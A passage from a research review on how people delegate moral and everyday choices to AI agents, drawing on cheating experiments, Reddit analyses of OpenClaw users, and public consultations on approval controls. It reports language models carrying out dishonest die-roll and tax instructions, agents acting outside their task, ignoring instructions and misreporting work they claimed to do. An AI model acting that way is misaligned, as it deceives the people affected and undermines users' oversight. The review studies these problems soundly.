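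The program could earn more only by making false reports. Anyone who thought about it for a moment would realise this, so the dial mostly spared people from having to say it. *Tempted to cheat*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview with the researchers, compares this to asking someone to minimise your tax burden and then looking the other way.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the difference between the dial and the other methods. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only one of them as honest, so anyone who moved it even one notch from perfect accuracy counted as a cheat, including people who weren't sure what the middle settings did. Someone who picked a setting at random would count as honest about 14% of the time, which is almost exactly what they found. That doesn't mean participants chose at random, and the main results held when the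 researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

### Dishonest instructions to people and machines

People usually instruct a personal agent in words, so the next experiment is closer to Maya's situation. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot on how to report the rolls. Some hinted at what they wanted. According to Scientific American, one wrote that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

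Participants judged that about 25% of their own instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Independent readers put the share at 40%. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. This is mildly reassuring about agents that take written instructions, but these participants had to say something about how to report the numbers, while a request like "Answer Lena for me" includes nothing about how to answer.

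The behavior of human and machine agents differed far more than the instructions did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them a bonus for doing what the instructions intended. They also gave the instructions to language models. In a further experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.

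A human assistant is therefore a check on the person giving the orders, and someone who switches to a machine can lose that check without becoming less honest. These tests used four models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), and newer models might refuse more often.

The researchers tried several warnings to make the models refuse. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. General reminders about honesty and fairness were less effective, and three of the four models usually still complied with requests to cheat. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add the ban. A company could add it automatically but would have to anticipate each kind of cheating.

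People can also get a dishonest result by choosing a dishonest agent. In a supplementary experiment, participants saw how different agents had reported earlier rolls and picked one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human.

### Cooperation with full control over the agent

If delegating changes people's choices only because their instructions are vague, people with complete control over their agent should choose as they would without an agent. Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis are testing this with four games and 3,200 participants. The German research centre RC Trust (2026) describes the design and first results. Depending on the type of agent, participants write the rules, set the goal, choose the training data or write the prompt. They play for themselves in one situation, have to delegate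 in another, and choose between the two in a third.

One of the games is the dictator game. In the other three, the result also depends on what a second player does:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, but both do better if both cooperate.
- In the stag hunt, cooperating pays best, but only if the other player cooperates too.
- In the snowdrift game, each player would rather leave a shared job to the other, but would do it alone if the other refused.

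Delegation reduced cooperation in these three games but made people more generous in the dictator game than when they played it themselves. Across all four games, people were more likely to delegate again when delegating had earned them more money.

The dictator game is the clearest test of selfishness among the four games, and the moral cost hypothesis predicts the wrong result for it. The recipient can't do anything, so an allocator who keeps the money can't justify it by what the other player might do. In the other three games, people may have cooperated less because they expected the other side to do the same, which would be caution and need not involve guilt.

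Tontrup and Sprigman got the opposite result with the same basic game, but their allocators chose to involve ChatGPT and waited a long time for it. Terrucha and Köbis's participants sometimes had to delegate. They also had to specify how their agent should behave, which may have made them think about what was fair. Until someone varies these features separately, it is too early to say whether delegation generally makes people more selfish or more generous. But people's choices evidently changed even when they had full control over the instructions.

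*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* examines how people act when the other player may have let a language model decide. Participants could delegate secretly, and did so about 41% of the time. Players who didn't know whether they faced a person or a model made choices that produced about the same payoffs as those of players who knew they faced a person (0.71 versus 0.69 on the experiment's index).

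### Blame and the emotional buffer

*Rise of the machines* (Candrian and Scherer, 2022) describes delegation as a transfer of power and a loss of control, and cites research showing that people tend to delegate too little. But having someone else make or carry out a choice can also soften the guilt or regret it might bring.

People also use each other to distance themselves from choices. Roberto (2018) describes eight experiments by Mary Steffel and Elanor Williams in which participants were more likely to ask others to choose for them when a choice felt difficult. The World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016) summarises related research in which people were especially keen to hand off choices that would affect others when all the options were unattractive.

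Avoiding blame is only part of the reason people delegate. In an experiment described in Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, participants were more likely to hand over the task of making a reservation when it was for their boss than for themselves, even if the boss would never know who had made it. They seem to have wanted to avoid feeling responsible if someone else had a bad evening.

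In the World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016), participants cared less about the other person's expertise than about whether that person had the authority to take responsibility. They delegated less if they would remain officially responsible, and avoided delegating to lower-status people because they expected to be blamed anyway. This suggests that an AI agent should do little to protect people from blame, since it has no job to lose and no status. Yet *Hiding Behind Machines* finds that, after a bad outcome, observers may judge people who delegated to a machine more leniently than those who delegated to a person. The paper suggests that this leniency is an unreflective tendency rather than a considered moral view, because it appeared when separate groups judged the cases.

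*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) provides the best evidence about AI as a buffer because its participants had nothing to gain. They chose between donating a $5 mosquito net for one child and $7 of vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could also leave the choice to an AI or, in another group, to a fellow participant, in which case they would never learn the outcome. One in ten donations was paid out.

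Among 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In larger German and American samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Most people still decided for themselves, and many of Park and colleagues' participants similarly refused to let an AI advisor act. Those who delegated also felt less responsible, and the difference was larger when they delegated to the AI.

Participants rated the AI's moral ability higher when they could delegate a real donation to it than when the choice was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). When the available delegate was human, their rating of AI was the same in both cases. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people convince themselves that the AI is morally capable so they can delegate the choice with a clear conscience. The effect is small but consistent with the first study, where 44% of the reasons for choosing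 the AI were that it would make a better decision, although participants had no information about how it worked. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of other participants, the same kind of people hardly anyone trusted to make a better decision.

### Relief and escape

In both the donation experiment and the die-roll experiment, people delegate a choice that makes them morally uncomfortable, but I wouldn't judge them the same way. Someone who can't choose between a mosquito net and vitamins wants relief from the burden of choosing. Either option helps children, and she gains nothing herself. In the die-roll experiment, a person who turns the dial towards profit is trying to escape responsibility for something he shouldn't do at all.

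*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* defends some delegation of tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. It partly accepts the usual objection that whoever delegates is still responsible for having delegated, but argues that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself couldn't be. For example, two sides in a conflict go to an arbitrator so that they don't have to settle it themselves.

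Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, is stricter. He thinks users of language models must keep control of the knowledge behind a decision, judge it independently, and be able to justify and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, delegation risks becoming "moral abdication". The people who left their donation to an unexplained AI would fail this test. The test seems too harsh when both options are good, but it works well for the dial.

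A more practical test is whether the person would still delegate if they had to answer for the result. Steffel's participants delegated less when they remained officially responsible, so some of them were probably trying to escape responsibility. Suppose Maya has two honest drafts for Lena and can't decide which is kinder. If she would happily defend either one, letting the agent pick is a relief from a hard choice. But if she forgot the dinner, writes "Just make it OK with Lena" and hopes the agent will blame the meeting, she is using the agent to tell a lie she doesn't want to tell.

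### Lena isn't a stranger

The die-roll and dictator games involve small sums, and nobody has to face the recipient afterwards. Lena knows Maya, will probably ask about the evening, and receives the message under Maya's name. These differences could weaken the buffer. But a personal agent handles far more choices than an experiment involves, and Köbis and colleagues point out that frequent delegation can increase the total amount of dishonesty even if people are no more dishonest each time.

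People's reasons for delegating also differ. In both the die-roll and tax experiments with written instructions, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time. Maya delegates because she is busy, and may not be thinking about guilt at all. We can't learn how often tired people avoid a moral choice by accident from an experiment that offers the agent mainly as a way to avoid one.

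Researchers can also count falsely reported die rolls more easily than dishonest apologies. If Tom's agent apologizes without mentioning that he forgot the dinner, Maya would call that evasive, though Tom would call it kind. A study of everyday delegation would have to ask users what they consider honest before comparing the messages they write with the ones they let an agent send.

The biggest gap may be that these experiments mostly measure what people ask an agent to do. Maya's agent can blame the meeting without any hint from her, because the meeting is in her calendar and apologies often include excuses. She then only has to leave the message alone for the false excuse to stand. Hüholt and Szech cite earlier research in which people didn't correct a machine's decision when it benefited them. If Lena writes back "Oh, you poor thing, don't worry about it," Maya can only be honest by correcting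 both the agent and Lena and admitting that she forgot.

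## How do people manage agents that already act for them?

OpenClaw users already have an agent that acts for them. One had it build a script that pays for parking at the times when they used to get tickets. Another was arranging to give it a phone number and a debit card. Both wrote about it on Reddit, where Ma and colleagues gathered 73,093 posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw. These people weren't responding to a researcher's task or question, so the posts reflect what users found worth mentioning, which may differ from what happens to them most often.

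### How a language model coded the posts

The researchers started with 1.1 million posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its two earlier names. A language model removed promotions, secondhand opinions and anything else that wasn't a first-person account. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then picked one excerpt from each remaining post and labelled the main value at stake, the part of the agent involved, whether the value was met, and any consequence the writer reported. In one example from the instructions, "I am an absolute beginner and do not know where to start" is labelled as usability for everyone, with the value unmet and no consequence reported.

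The model chose from 21 values. Twelve, including privacy, autonomy and calmness, come from Friedman and colleagues' list. Ma and colleagues added the other nine, including affordability and dependability, after reading 50 posts. They sorted all 21 into six groups.

| Group | What it covers | Posts in which the value was met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous Operation | Pursuing one's own goals, well-being, peace of mind | 77.3% |
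| Reviewability | Seeing, approving and answering for what the agent does | 53.9% |
| Affordable Operation | Money and computing resources | 47.9% |
| Dependable Operation | Whether the agent keeps working and can be repaired | 46.9% |
| Bounded Reach | What the agent may access, and who controls that | 44.4% |
| Equitable Access | Who can use the agent at all | 42.8% |

Equitable Access scored lowest partly because OpenClaw is hard to install. One user failed three times and moved to a hosted version.

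A group might also score low because its posts concern parts of the agent that disappoint everybody. To allow for this, the researchers calculated an expected rate for each group:

expected rate = Σ (share of the group's posts about a part × rate at which all posts about that part were met)

Autonomous Operation's actual rate of 77.3% is still high compared with its expected rate of 60.3%. Bounded Reach was 10.8 points below its expected rate. The method doesn't work well for Affordable Operation. More than half of that group's posts are about billing and resource use, and the group contains 96% of all posts on that subject, so the calculation mostly compares the group with itself.

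### How far to trust the percentages

Six people working in pairs checked the model's labels on 400 posts. They accepted its choice of value 94% of the time and its choice of consequence 96% of the time. The true accuracy is probably lower, because the checkers saw the model's answers before giving their own, and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to refine the definitions.

The model also did much worse on rare values. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed cases, it scored 0.94 when common values counted for more, but only 0.64 when each value counted equally. The figures for common values such as autonomy and affordability are therefore more reliable than those for rare ones such as informed consent.

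Even a perfect coder would have counted posts rather than people, and one enthusiast can write a hundred posts. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) give another reason to be cautious about post counts in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They listed 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts about various agents, then asked 73 experienced users which ones they had experienced. How often a failure came up on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many of these users had experienced it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Reddit is better for finding out what can go wrong than how often it does.

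Ma and colleagues also define "value" very broadly, as whatever a person considers important in life, so it covers the price of a subscription as well as honesty. Five values account for 71% of the posts: autonomy, dependability, affordability, careful use of resources, and usability for everyone. A post about any of these may not involve a value-laden decision like Maya's. The 77.3% for Autonomous Operation means that users who wrote about pursuing their own goals, their well-being or their peace of mind mostly felt that the agent helped. The figure doesn't show whether the agent made the choices they would have made.

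### Getting the work and supervising it

About 45,000 of the posts mention a consequence for the writer. The value was met in 67.7% of those about whether the agent got the job done and 76.1% of those about time saved or lost. The figures were much lower for the money and resources the agent used (34.7%), the work of supervising it (29.4%), and exposure to risk (10.7%). In all six groups, most posts about supervision work described an unmet value. Ma and colleagues conclude that supervision is a burden of delegating itself, whatever the user cares about.

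But some of this contrast comes from the labels. "Task effectiveness" covers both successes and failures, whereas "supervision workload" covers monitoring effort, mental load and "babysitting". Someone who briefly checks a log and finds no problems is unlikely to write a post that fits the second label. Similarly, a post about exposure to data loss will rarely be positive.

Under a different set of labels, the value was met in 67.7% of posts about approval steps and other points where a user can intervene, compared with 54.6% of all posts. Users seem fairly satisfied with having such controls, even though many complain about the work of supervising.

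Ma and colleagues conclude that watching an agent takes users little effort, while having to answer during a run is a heavy burden, especially if they have already approved the step or can't see the question. In the excerpts, one user kept getting permission requests from their Mac Mini for things they had just told it to do. Another ran OpenClaw on a machine where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step by hand. A third switched to an interface that displayed the agent's steps and called it "a huge sanity saver". This user could look whenever they liked, and the agent kept running if they didn't.

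### One job, from instruction to outcome

Ma and colleagues call the pattern in these posts "value-sensitive delegation". A value depends on a condition the user sets for the agent, such as what it may spend, what it may access, or when it must ask the user. Whether the user can protect the value depends on when they can still change that condition.

One user delegated guest-post outreach, which means offering to write articles for other people's websites, and gave the agent instructions before the run. During the run, the agent "didn't just say yes to everything" and "pushed back" on a topic outside the user's expertise. The user didn't have to answer any questions then, because the refusal followed from the earlier instructions. Afterwards, the user could judge the agent by the result. Ma and colleagues say that success in such posts meant outreach that closed.

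The value at stake was probably honesty about what the user knows. The instructions protected it, and they needed to be written before the agent contacted anyone. Without them, the agent might have promised an article on a subject the user couldn't write about, and the user would have found out only once an editor was expecting it. A test that counted only completed deals would have scored that deal as a success.

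Costs are harder to control in advance. One user discovered they had been "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day". Their agent was checking every half hour whether anything was scheduled, and each check used a paid Anthropic model. Another user had set an alert for messages that used more than 40,000 tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. Messages still went above 100,000 tokens, even when the user typed only "test". The alert couldn't stop the spending, so Ma and colleagues recommend a limit that the agent can't exceed.

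The concept is the researchers' interpretation of the posts, based on 240 excerpts that one of them labelled. They didn't follow users over time, so they haven't shown that people who set more conditions in advance end up happier. Setting conditions also requires foresight. Maya has to realize that her agent might blame the meeting before she can tell it not to.

### Five tasks for twenty students

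Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, observed 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech using OpenClaw for the first time. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent comparable to OpenClaw. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they completed five tasks with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent after each task on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
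| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted the agent to ask for approval far more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted it significantly less with the email than with the file search, the internships or the submission check. The submission check had the highest stakes, yet the students wanted approval least for it, so high stakes can't explain the difference.

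Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others. They also classed the submission check as irreversible, since a student can't easily take back a submitted assignment. But the agent only said which file was the right one, and the student could open it before doing anything with it. The results therefore fit an even simpler explanation, that people want more say when an agent acts than when it advises. Park and colleagues found the same difference when they asked people whether they would consult an AI advisor or let it act.

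The researchers say they can't separate these explanations, because the email differed from the submission check in several ways at once. They propose varying reversibility and visibility independently. For example, an agent could post a public comment that the student can delete, or permanently erase a private file that nobody else would miss. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, so the email was the first action they saw the agent take that affected another person.

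### Regret about an email they had asked for

Pochampally and colleagues use "delegation regret" narrowly, to mean regretting that an agent did something you wouldn't have authorised, even if it did it well. They distinguish it from the disappointment of trusting a system that makes a mistake, and from the confusion of not knowing what a system has done or why.

After the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One thought sending it without asking was risky but added that the agent "did a good job with the information provided". In the planning task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file in their folder, and one of them complained that it hadn't mentioned the file.

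But the agent hadn't disobeyed anyone by sending the email, because the task was to draft and send it. One student admitted telling it to send the message but still thought it should have waited, since they might have wanted to add or remove something. This seems reasonable, because the student had agreed to email the professor before there was a draft to approve. Maya is in the same position when she types "Answer Lena for me."

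The evidence that students regretted delegating is weaker than the evidence that they wanted to approve the email. The researchers didn't ask about regret. They inferred it from the ratings and from comments, which they had prompted by asking for the most confusing or risky part of each task. A student can point out a risk without wishing that the agent had done nothing. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so some students may just have disliked it. The study supports the claim that good output isn't enough to satisfy people when an agent sends something they haven't seen, but it doesn't establish how much of the discomfort was about authorisation and how much was about the email itself.

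Agents also act without authorisation in ordinary use. Among the 6,623 failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, 7.5% involved an agent doing work outside its task, and 4.2% involved an agent taking a consequential step without asking. Only 1.2% were complaints that an agent asked too often. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that the agent kept running without making progress. These posts came mostly from communities of programmers, who may have more trouble with endless loops than with personal tasks such as emailing a professor.

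### How users cope

The participants in Singapore coped with uncertainty by asking for more facts or attaching conditions to their answers. People with a working agent can also change its setup, and the best-documented strategy is setting limits beforehand. Besides the user with the guest posts, Ma and colleagues quote one whose single rule for outgoing messages was "nothing sends without a human." When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants how they would respond to a failure, changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term measure, making up 36% of the long-term measures proposed. One of them tells the agent not to write code until they have agreed on the scope, and limits its time and number of attempts.

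However, agents sometimes ignore their users' explicit instructions, as they did in 13% of the failures on Reddit. A rule that Maya writes in plain English therefore protects her less than a setting that prevents the agent from sending messages at all.

**People say they prefer to start with low stakes.** Nine of the 20 students would use OpenClaw only for low-risk personal tasks, and on average the students agreed that they would be comfortable only in a low-risk setting (4.00 out of 5). There is less evidence that people begin with small tasks and work their way up. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. This is consistent with a cautious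 start, but the data show how much freedom people gave the agent, not whether their first tasks were small. Some OpenClaw users kept giving the agent more powers without describing any trial period.

**Separate machines and accounts.** OpenClaw needs a lot of access to be useful. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists account credentials, local files and third-party plugins among its requirements, and points out that this access makes it an attractive target for attackers. Some users respond by keeping the agent away from their own computer. One runs it on a rented server so that it can't see their files, and another creates a separate virtual machine for each agent. These are individual posts, so they don't show how many people take such precautions.

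Evidence for separate accounts is even thinner. The students used a test email account because the researchers had set it up, though they were somewhat hesitant about connecting their real ones (3.85 out of 5). A separate account would also defeat the purpose of some errands. If Maya's agent apologised from its own address, Lena would get the apology from software rather than from Maya.

**Watching.** More experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, according to The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Since experienced users also approve fewer steps in advance, they seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, which only works while they are paying attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found, through interviews and a follow-up survey, that how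 closely software practitioners monitor an agent depends on the risk and their trust in it, but also on time and fatigue. One Reddit user, whose post Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, watched so closely that the work took several times longer than doing it alone.

Many users check the agent's work afterwards because they have learned not to rely on its own account. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' study always looks at the code changes instead of the agent's summary. The habit makes sense, since about 10% of the Reddit failures involved an agent misreporting what it had done. One user found that a file the agent claimed to have updated had never changed. The students also wanted to check the submission file themselves, even though they thought the agent had found the right one.

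Checking also works only if people know where to look. Participants in Mittal and colleagues' study expected the most serious failures, such as an agent getting around a security control, to be among the hardest to notice. So the fact that people check their agents doesn't show that checking keeps them safe.

**Withdrawing permission.** There is hardly any evidence of how many people withdraw permissions they have given an agent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that most of the five commercial agents it examined let users control permissions after setting them, while few of the systems in the research literature let users edit or revoke them. The existence of these controls doesn't show how many people use them. In Mittal and colleagues' study, participants who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced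 it were more likely to rewrite their instructions or check the work by hand. Perhaps the experience reminded them that the agent needs access to do its job.

Ma and colleagues found similar behaviour after repeated failures. Users switched to another model, moved the agent to another host or gave it easier work, but they rarely stopped delegating. One user planned to replace a failing model, then try a cloud service if the replacement also fell short. Lowering expectations may be one of the most common ways users cope, but it only protects them from disappointment.

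Experience also seems to make failures less alarming. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than those who only thought it could happen, by 0.6 points out of 5, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to deal with it. But Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent agent users, so people who had quit using agents after a bad experience were unlikely to take part. The Reddit posts have a similar gap, because someone who uninstalls OpenClaw after it sends a friend one terrible message may never write about it again.

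## What do people ask to see, approve and undo?

Reddit posts show what people complain about once an agent is acting for them. In two public consultations in 2025, wider groups gave their views on how agents should behave. In both, people wanted to approve important actions before the agent took them.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project wants the public to have a say in how AI develops. Every other month it runs a Global Dialogue, a survey of people around the world who answer through an online interface and explain their reasons, according to its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. The sixth Global Dialogue was about agents.

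The main result comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, in which around eight in ten respondents preferred an agent that asks before it acts in high-stakes settings, even if asking makes it slower. These settings included handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics. The project only paraphrases the question, so it is unclear how much slower the agent would be. Respondents may have imagined anything from a ten-second pause to an afternoon's wait while the user is in a meeting.

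The Collective Intelligence Project said in a reply to a reader that its sample was 1,000 people from around 70 countries. That is about 14 people per country, enough to compare continents roughly but too few to show what people in Brazil or Japan want. Prolific, a company that finds participants for online research, recruits the respondents and balances the sample by region, population size and demographics. The respondents are still people who take online surveys, and many use AI heavily, with about 53% of those aged 18 to 35 and 42% of older adults using it every day. Hardly any had let it handle money, so most were predicting how they would feel about an agent with access to their bank account.

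The question did at least make respondents weigh having the agent ask first against having a slower agent. Nearly everyone can say they want control if a survey question doesn't require them to give anything up for it. The Collective Intelligence Project explains in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it uses tradeoffs, such as oversight against effort, to find out which preferences people put first. But respondents who accept a slower agent in a survey don't have to wait for it.

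### The Industry-Wide Forum

The second consultation, the Industry-Wide Forum, gave people time to learn about agents before they gave their final answers. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the forum, which the lab ran in November 2025 with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The 503 participants came from the United States and India.

The lab used Deliberative Polling. Participants fill in a survey, read briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts. Then they fill in the survey again. The aim is to learn what people would think if they had the time and information to consider a subject properly. The method suits research on agents because many people have never used one.

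Participants favoured agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before finalising an action. Stanford and Meta's summaries give no percentages from before or after the discussions, so we can't tell whether the approval requirement persuaded most of the cautious participants or only a few.

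Participants in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* consistently prioritised knowing when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture over standardised ones, but wanted the agent to ask about that culture rather than infer it from location or language. An agent that didn't ask might write to a user's grandmother with a formal greeting because she lives in Chennai, even though the family has always been informal.

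The two consultations are less independent than they look. The Collective Intelligence Project developed its survey in close partnership with the Forum and helped to vet the Forum's briefing materials. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* lists the Project as an adviser. The six companies also have an interest in the result, because if people will accept agents in banking and medicine as long as there is an approval button, a company can add the button and sell the agent. The Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions also vetted the materials, which should have limited any slant, but the same result from a consultation without industry partners would be reassuring.

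### When people can choose more control

In a separate forum with Meta, also in November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) asked 319 Americans about AI glasses that can record what the wearer sees. This time the lab published figures from before and after the discussions. Participants rated three proposals for when the glasses should capture something.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
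| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The glasses decide by themselves | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| The glasses decide, but interrupt to ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| The glasses capture only when the wearer tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |

Asking first came a distant second, and discussion barely changed its average rating (5.57 before and 5.61 after). Support rose by almost five percentage points, mainly because fewer people said they didn't know, but opposition rose too. When participants imagined a future ten years from now in which many people wear such glasses, support for asking first fell from 46.9% to 40.5%, though the change in the average rating wasn't statistically significant.

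This makes the "eight in ten" figure harder to interpret. If the Collective Intelligence Project offered only a choice between an agent that asks first and one that goes ahead, people who want an agent to act only when told to would have picked the one that asks. Some of them might have chosen a third option if there had been one.

The comparison has limits, because glasses also record bystanders, and the phrase "interrupt my experience" makes asking sound unpleasant. Participants could support more than one proposal, and many did, so support after the discussions adds up to 147.5%. Some wanted an exception for emergencies, when the glasses would switch on by themselves, and some thought that disabled people who rely on the glasses to interpret their surroundings shouldn't have to keep granting permission.

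### What people ask to see

People who ask for "transparency" can mean different things. Suppose Maya tells her agent to divide $200 between a charity that treats malaria and one that runs a local food bank.

| Request | What Maya might ask | What the answer helps her do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons | Why does malaria get $150? | Notice that the agent ranks lives saved above helping neighbours |
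| Sources | Where does the cost per treatment come from? | Check the facts |
| Uncertainty | How sure are you that I'd want this split? | Decide whether to take over |
| Proof of action | Did the money arrive? | Stop worrying about it, or try again |
| Ownership | Does your maker earn anything from either charity? | Judge whose interests the agent serves |

An answer to one of these questions may not help with another. The agent could cite excellent sources for the cost of malaria treatment and still misjudge how much Maya cares about her own town. It could also explain the split clearly even though the payment has failed.

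Many participants in the Global Dialogues wanted agents to explain their reasoning. The clearest requests for sources and proof come from the open-ended answers in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues. One respondent wanted a research assistant to give "page numbers and a hyperlink" to the exact place in a document. If an agent cancelled a subscription, the same person simply wanted it to "show [them] proof that it did". Agents sometimes report work they haven't done, so good proof would come from outside the agent, such as a confirmation email from the streaming company.

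There is less evidence that people ask about uncertainty. The published summaries of the two consultations don't mention it, and the best example is the man in the end-of-life workshops who wanted to see 60% yes and 40% no. People may not think to ask how sure an agent is until they see it answer a question with no clear answer.

Someone else in those workshops said that trust depends on who owns and runs the agent. In the Global Dialogues, respondents trusted AI chatbots more than any other source they rated except family doctors, and well above elected representatives and civil servants. But even in Asia, where trust in AI companies was relatively high, only about one in three respondents generally trusted them. People may be trusting a chatbot's helpful manner without thinking much about the company behind it. If an agent told Maya about its maker's commission, she would have a reason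 to consider both.

The Forum participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. Telling people this would mainly protect those who receive an agent's messages, like Lena, rather than the agent's own user.

### What people ask to control

Approving a step beforehand is most useful when the step can't be undone, like sending a message or making a payment. It also lets people find out what they want by reacting to a draft. Wheeler and colleagues quote one respondent who wanted an agent to adjust health routines "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes", and another who was happy for an agent to find and coordinate appointment times if it asked before confirming one. Both asked to approve the steps that committed them to something rather than every step.

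Limits by task save people from answering the same question repeatedly. Maya could let the agent pay regular bills, forbid it to donate more than $200, and keep apologies for herself. The Forum participants similarly separated low-risk errands from medical or financial ones. But people don't necessarily want to write all the rules. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) asked people about system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a chatbot behaves. Only 8.3% wanted to edit these without restriction, while 20.2% wanted to set them according to their preferences, which would let them adjust a few settings without writing the prompt from scratch. One participant explained, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI".

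Users may not be the right people to set every limit. In the glasses forum, 83.5% of participants ended up agreeing that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in private, but 80.4% supported letting workplaces and schools decide how they are used there. Similarly, if an agent reads Maya's work email, her employer and colleagues have a stake in what it may forward.

Being able to interrupt an agent helps when it starts well and then goes wrong, or when the user notices a problem too late to refuse permission. The published summaries of the two consultations don't report any demand for this. But the most common complaint in Mittal and colleagues' collection of Reddit failures was that an agent kept running without making progress, which a stop button would let the user end. People probably don't think to ask for one until they have seen this happen.

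Undo lets people reverse mistakes they discover afterwards and decisions they change their minds about. Respondents in the Global Dialogues wanted it to be easy, but some actions can't be undone, and then people need someone to put things right. Among respondents who used AI daily for work, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI makes an error. Three-quarters of respondents thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes caused by AI were very important. A refund would deal with a donation to the wrong charity, but it wouldn't help if the agent had sent Lena a cold message.

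### What people mention without a prompt

People rarely bring up these controls unprompted. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents, "How would you like the AI system to perform the task for you?" One researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers into eight categories, and an answer could belong to several. About 66% asked the AI to help or work alongside the person, and 48% asked it to do the task itself. Only 8.8% explicitly kept some form of review, approval or final say, and 3.3% asked for sources, reasons or confirmation that the agent had done something.

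These percentages are shares of answers, not of people. The 8.8% that mentioned oversight is about 190 answers, and each of the 289 respondents could give up to nine. So between about 22 and 190 people mentioned oversight at least once. Even the maximum is only about 66% of respondents, which is below eight in ten.

Part of the gap could come from who received the question. Anyone who wanted the AI to do none of a task skipped it, and those people may care most about control. But this can explain only a little. Respondents chose "none" in 16% of the 2,601 ratings, or about 416 times. If all 416 had instead produced an answer asking for oversight, the share would have been

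(190 + 416) / (2,156 + 416) ≈ 24%

The same calculation for transparency gives about 19%. Both assumptions are extreme, since a person who wants to do the whole task alone has no agent to oversee.

The wording can explain much more. Wheeler and colleagues' question invites people to describe the work, so they may leave out controls they would still want, just as few people would mention brakes if asked how a taxi should get them to the airport. Immediately before the question, respondents had to imagine an AI system that could do the task completely, which may have made supervision seem unnecessary. The study's tasks included finding recipes and making packing lists, whereas the Global Dialogues asked about money and medicine.

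The categories also undercount user control. Someone who wrote "Help me check things and remind me" didn't ask to approve anything, but an agent that only helps and reminds still leaves the decisions to its user. Many of the 66% who asked for help may have assumed they would stay in charge.

We can't tell from wording how much people would give up for these controls. People may care about them even though few mention them unprompted, and the many who want them when prompted might not put up with the interruptions for months. The prompted answers suggest which settings people would accept if a designer offered them, while the unprompted ones suggest that people will specify little by themselves. Maya would probably tick "ask me first" in a survey, but her request, "Answer Lena for me", doesn't mention it. If approval matters for messages like this one, the agent's makers should switch it on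 by default.

### Feeling in control, and wanting the right thing later

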